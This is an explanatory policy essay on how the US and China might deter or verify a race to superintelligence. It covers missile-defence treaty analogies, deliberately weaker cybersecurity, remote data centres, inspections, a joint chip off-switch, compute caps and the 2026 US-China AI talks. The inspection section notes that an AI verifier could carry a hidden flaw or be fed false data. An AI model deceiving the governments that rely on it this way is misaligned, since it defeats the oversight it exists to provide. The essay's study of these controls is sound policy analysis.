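The treaty kept both countries vulnerable because each feared that a rival able to shoot down most incoming missiles might strike first, expecting to survive a weakened response. A country facing such a rival would want to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis. The treaty allowed each side two defended areas with up to 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia,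 that violated the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw, so that it could build defences against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iran. American officials said these defences would be far too small to stop Russia's arsenal, but Russia worried that they would grow. An AI treaty could fail in the same way, because a project's owner will always have good reason to want protection against weaker enemies.

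An AI treaty might ban underground data centres and limit the air defences around the largest sites. Both governments would save money and years of construction, and neither would fear that its rival's project was about to become safe from a strike. Satellites could detect tunnels and missile batteries but not better cybersecurity or staff vetting, so the treaty would preserve the option of a limited strike but not of sabotage, which is less likely to start a war. If Mazarr is right that conventional strikes between the superpowers could achieve little, that option may be of little use to them.

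The comparison with missile defence has another weakness. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that the superpowers stayed vulnerable to nuclear attack mainly because missile defence is so difficult, not because Washington liked being vulnerable. Under the ABM Treaty, both sides agreed to give up defences that hardly worked. A ban on burying AI projects would be just as easy to accept if burial offered little protection, but it would change little. If burial works, a ban would matter much more, and a government that hoped to win the race would have more reason to cheat.

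### Stopping short of the best cybersecurity

Delaney suggests that the United States not pursue the highest of RAND's five security levels, but only as advice for people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence. A project at level 4 should withstand routine hacking by the most capable states, while one at level 5 should also withstand most of their top-priority operations. If American projects stopped at level 4, rivals could see more of the work and disrupt it more easily by cyberattack, so those rivals would have less need for missiles.

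This would have been no sacrifice for American companies in July 2025, when none had reached even level 3, but it would become one when a project was close to superintelligence and its owner most wanted to protect it. A rival would also have trouble checking that the owner had kept its word. If it tried to break in and failed, it would not know whether the owner had cheated or its own hackers had done a poor job.

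Mueller warns that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. The American AI industry would be especially hard to keep vulnerable because it is large, has a lot of spare capacity and belongs to several private companies. Washington would have to persuade those companies to leave weaknesses in place. Even then, the weaknesses would reassure China only if it believed it could use them to do serious damage.

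### Can a project be open to a rival but closed to thieves?

A weakness that lets in Chinese intelligence might also let in criminals, terrorists or North Korea. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the most capable models away from such groups, which could use them to make biological weapons or attack power grids. Their plan therefore needs projects to be secure against theft while remaining vulnerable to disruption by a rival state.

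| What the owner leaves open | What a rival great power could do | What a weaker attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Networks below the highest security level | Spy on the project, disrupt it or steal the model | The same, if it acquired the skills of a leading state |
| A well-guarded building above ground | Destroy it with long-range missiles | Perhaps damage it with small drones |
| Power from the public grid | Cause a blackout | Cause a blackout, but probably a shorter one |

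Stopping at level 4 would still keep out most criminals. But any state with enough skill could exploit the remaining weaknesses, and such skills spread. In 2017, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals. It spread using a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. AI could give small groups abilities that only a few governments have today, and level 4 would then keep out fewer attackers each year.

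Suppose leaving a project at level 4 lowers the risk of war from 8% to 3%, but raises the risk that someone else steals the finished model from 1% to 11%. Leaving it there is worthwhile only if a war would be more than twice as bad as a theft. A nuclear war probably would be, unless the thief could use the model to cause a disaster on a similar scale.

Physical protection against thieves is easier to separate from protection against rival states, because few other groups possess long-range missiles. An owner can therefore leave its project vulnerable to a rival's missiles without exposing it much to thieves. But a missile strike is far more likely than hacking to start a war.

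### Data centres far from cities

Delaney agrees with the MAIM proposal's advice to build data centres away from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many of their missile silos. This is probably the easiest measure for a government to accept, because it protects that government's own citizens and doesn't depend on a rival doing the same. The main drawbacks are longer power lines and difficulty attracting staff.

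Keeping a data centre far from a city doesn't help much if the city depends on it. After the Iranian drone attacks of March 2026, two large Emirati banks had intermittent failures in their phone and mobile services, and the taxi and delivery company Careem needed 48 hours to recover fully, according to Inverarity's *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, points out that the same data centres often serve both armed forces and civilians.

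Owners could reduce this danger by training their most advanced models at sites that do nothing else. A rival could then attack the project without cutting off anyone's access to their bank. But it would also know exactly which sites to attack, and might be more tempted to attack them.

### Inspection

Inspections could let a rival check on an AI project instead of guessing about it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, which they compare to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory.

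MIRI considers this argument circular. A state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a project for crossing a red line unless it can tell when the project has crossed it, which requires the inspections the state is trying to obtain. It could threaten other targets, such as ports, but that would be punishment, with all its dangers. Inspections are therefore more likely to come from a bargain that both sides want. Delaney thinks they would want one if they were already holding each other back, because without one each would be tempted to break away first.

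Inspectors who read a project's code to check that it is harmless might also take what they learn home. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could do the checking on site and report only whether the project complied, though they call this speculative. Both governments would have to trust that AI, but the country that built it could hide a flaw in it, and the country under inspection could feed it false data.

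In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is a particularly bad fit for traditional arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. To check compliance with an agreement, inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies set standards that make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware. Companies might join to keep their access to valuable markets. These standards would help less with superintelligence, since a model trained for civilian customers could still be useful to an army.

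Inspection, unlike sabotage, can still work when a project is hardened, because the owner can let inspectors into a bunker. But the owner could later expel them. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb almost four years later. A superintelligence project might need only months, and a rival warned by the expulsion would still need some way to act.

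### A switch that both sides hold

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a "joint off-switch", without describing how it would work. AI chips could, for example, run only while both governments keep renewing their permission. Either government could then stop a project without hacking or bombing it.

A partial precedent is the American Thor nuclear missiles that Britain hosted from 1958 to 1963. A British and an American officer each had to turn a key to launch one, so either country could prevent a launch. But the two countries were allies, and neither lost much by not launching a missile.

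A shared switch would leave the model less exposed to theft than weak cybersecurity does. A criminal who stole the codes could stop the project for a while but could not copy the model. The owner could therefore protect everything else as well as it liked.

Its rival might misuse the switch, however, for example by shutting down American AI during a dispute over Taiwan. If each country held a switch over the other's projects, a country that used its switch would have to expect the same in return, although the country that was behind would lose less. The switch would also have to survive attempts to remove it by an owner with physical access to the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want governments to develop tamper-resistant controls for AI chips, but say remote methods of checking chips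 are still at an early stage. An owner could also keep a second set of chips without a switch, so the two governments would need to know where all the chips were.

### Earlier limits on chips and computing power

MIRI would rather stop a dangerous project before it starts. Under a rule against fully automated AI research, a project could go from acceptable to a decisive advantage in very little time, and a developer can approach the line in steps too small to justify a response. MIRI prefers earlier red lines, at chip factories and large data centres, which would give a state more time to try mild measures.

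Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement along these lines, which the United States and China would lead. It limits the number of calculations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Under these limits, a developer could not train a model similar to DeepSeek's R1 in the same way, because R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. The agreement would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models.

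The agreement would also restrict some AI research, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years from now 16 chips could do what takes 432 today. They think inspectors could monitor the research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

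They acknowledge that the world would go without useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse new surveillance powers. They concede that the political will does not exist yet, and expect governments to accept these drawbacks only if leaders come to believe that superintelligence might kill everyone. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to join, since a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

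Even this agreement would not make sabotage unnecessary. Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the violator's work in other ways. If that country had moved its chips into a bunker before expelling the inspectors, the others would again have few options short of war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out quickly if existing chips were left in place, but might need a decade or more if it had to rebuild the whole industry. An agreement that lets countries keep their chips may therefore need to limit hardening as well.

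### Would stopping make the owner safe?

All of these proposals assume that an owner will stop its project when a rival objects, but the owner has little reason to stop if it expects the rival to attack anyway. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, the political scientist Reid Pauly describes a related problem that he calls the assurance dilemma. When a state takes steps to make its threat more believable, it can weaken its promise not to attack if the other side complies.

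Suppose a project's owner estimates a 5% chance of attack if it continues and a 1% chance if it stops. Stopping lowers the risk by four percentage points. The rival then moves missiles into position to show that it is serious, and the owner's estimates rise to 8% and 6%. Stopping would now lower the risk by only two points, so the owner has less reason to give in, even though it thinks an attack is more likely.

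Pauly gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies, and a remedy for each. The cases come from disputes over nuclear weapons, but all three reasons could apply to AI.

A state that faces several demands may see little reason to meet one if pressure over the others will remain. South Africa saw little point in giving up its nuclear programme in the 1980s while sanctions over apartheid would continue. China might likewise doubt that halting an AI project would ease American pressure over trade or Taiwan. Rivals can address this by separating their demands, so that meeting one earns some relief.

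A state that gives in to one opponent may still face others. Iran had to consider Israel, which took no part in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. If an American project stopped at China's request, its leaders might still worry about Russian sabotage. So the state making the threat has to show that it can restrain others who might spoil the deal.

**Complying reveals secrets.** In the 1990s Iraq admitted only to the weapons work it thought its enemies already knew about. An AI company that opened its data centres to inspectors would similarly show its rival what to attack. Britain and the United States reassured Libya in 2003 by sharing what they already knew about its nuclear purchases, which showed that a confession would reveal little.

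Libya gave up its nuclear programme, and eight years later American and British aircraft helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. The United States left the Iran agreement in 2018 and bombed Iran in 2025. If Washington asks a government to stop an AI project, that government will remember both cases.

The United States and China are better placed to make a deal, because each could punish the other for breaking it and both could slow down at the same time. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack American AI would also accept limits on its own AI. Pauly adds that a promise need not be perfectly believable, since targets will take some risk to avoid a worse punishment. Hardening might even help, because an owner whose project could survive an attack can rely on a much less believable promise than an owner whose project is vulnerable.

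### What governments did in 2026

After the attacks in the Gulf, pressure grew for more protection. Balents (2026) recounts in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a target list naming dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* describes more frequent FBI contact with data-centre operators and a congressional hearing at which experts urged the federal government to do more to prevent attacks. A president who signed a treaty against fortification would be asking companies to protect their sites less, despite this pressure.

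International law offers a rival little support for a limited strike in peacetime. According to UNIDIR, a data centre can be a lawful target during a war if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. But Mueller notes that starting a merely preventive war is usually illegal. Inverarity wants an international legal framework to protect data centres. If that framework banned all attacks on them, it would outlaw the strikes held in reserve under MAIM, unless states made an exception for projects that broke agreed limits.

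Talks between the United States and China have not yet settled any of this. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. These steps fall far short of inspections or a promise not to attack data centres.

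Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be a modest start on verification, because inspectors from both countries would need tests they both trusted. After the Shenzhen meeting later that month, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work.

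The incident channel may be the most useful part. A government could use it to tell its rival that a failure at one of its data centres was an accident, before the rival misread its response. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments would also have to decide what to do about sabotage, since a warning about a ruined training run might go to the government that had ruined it.
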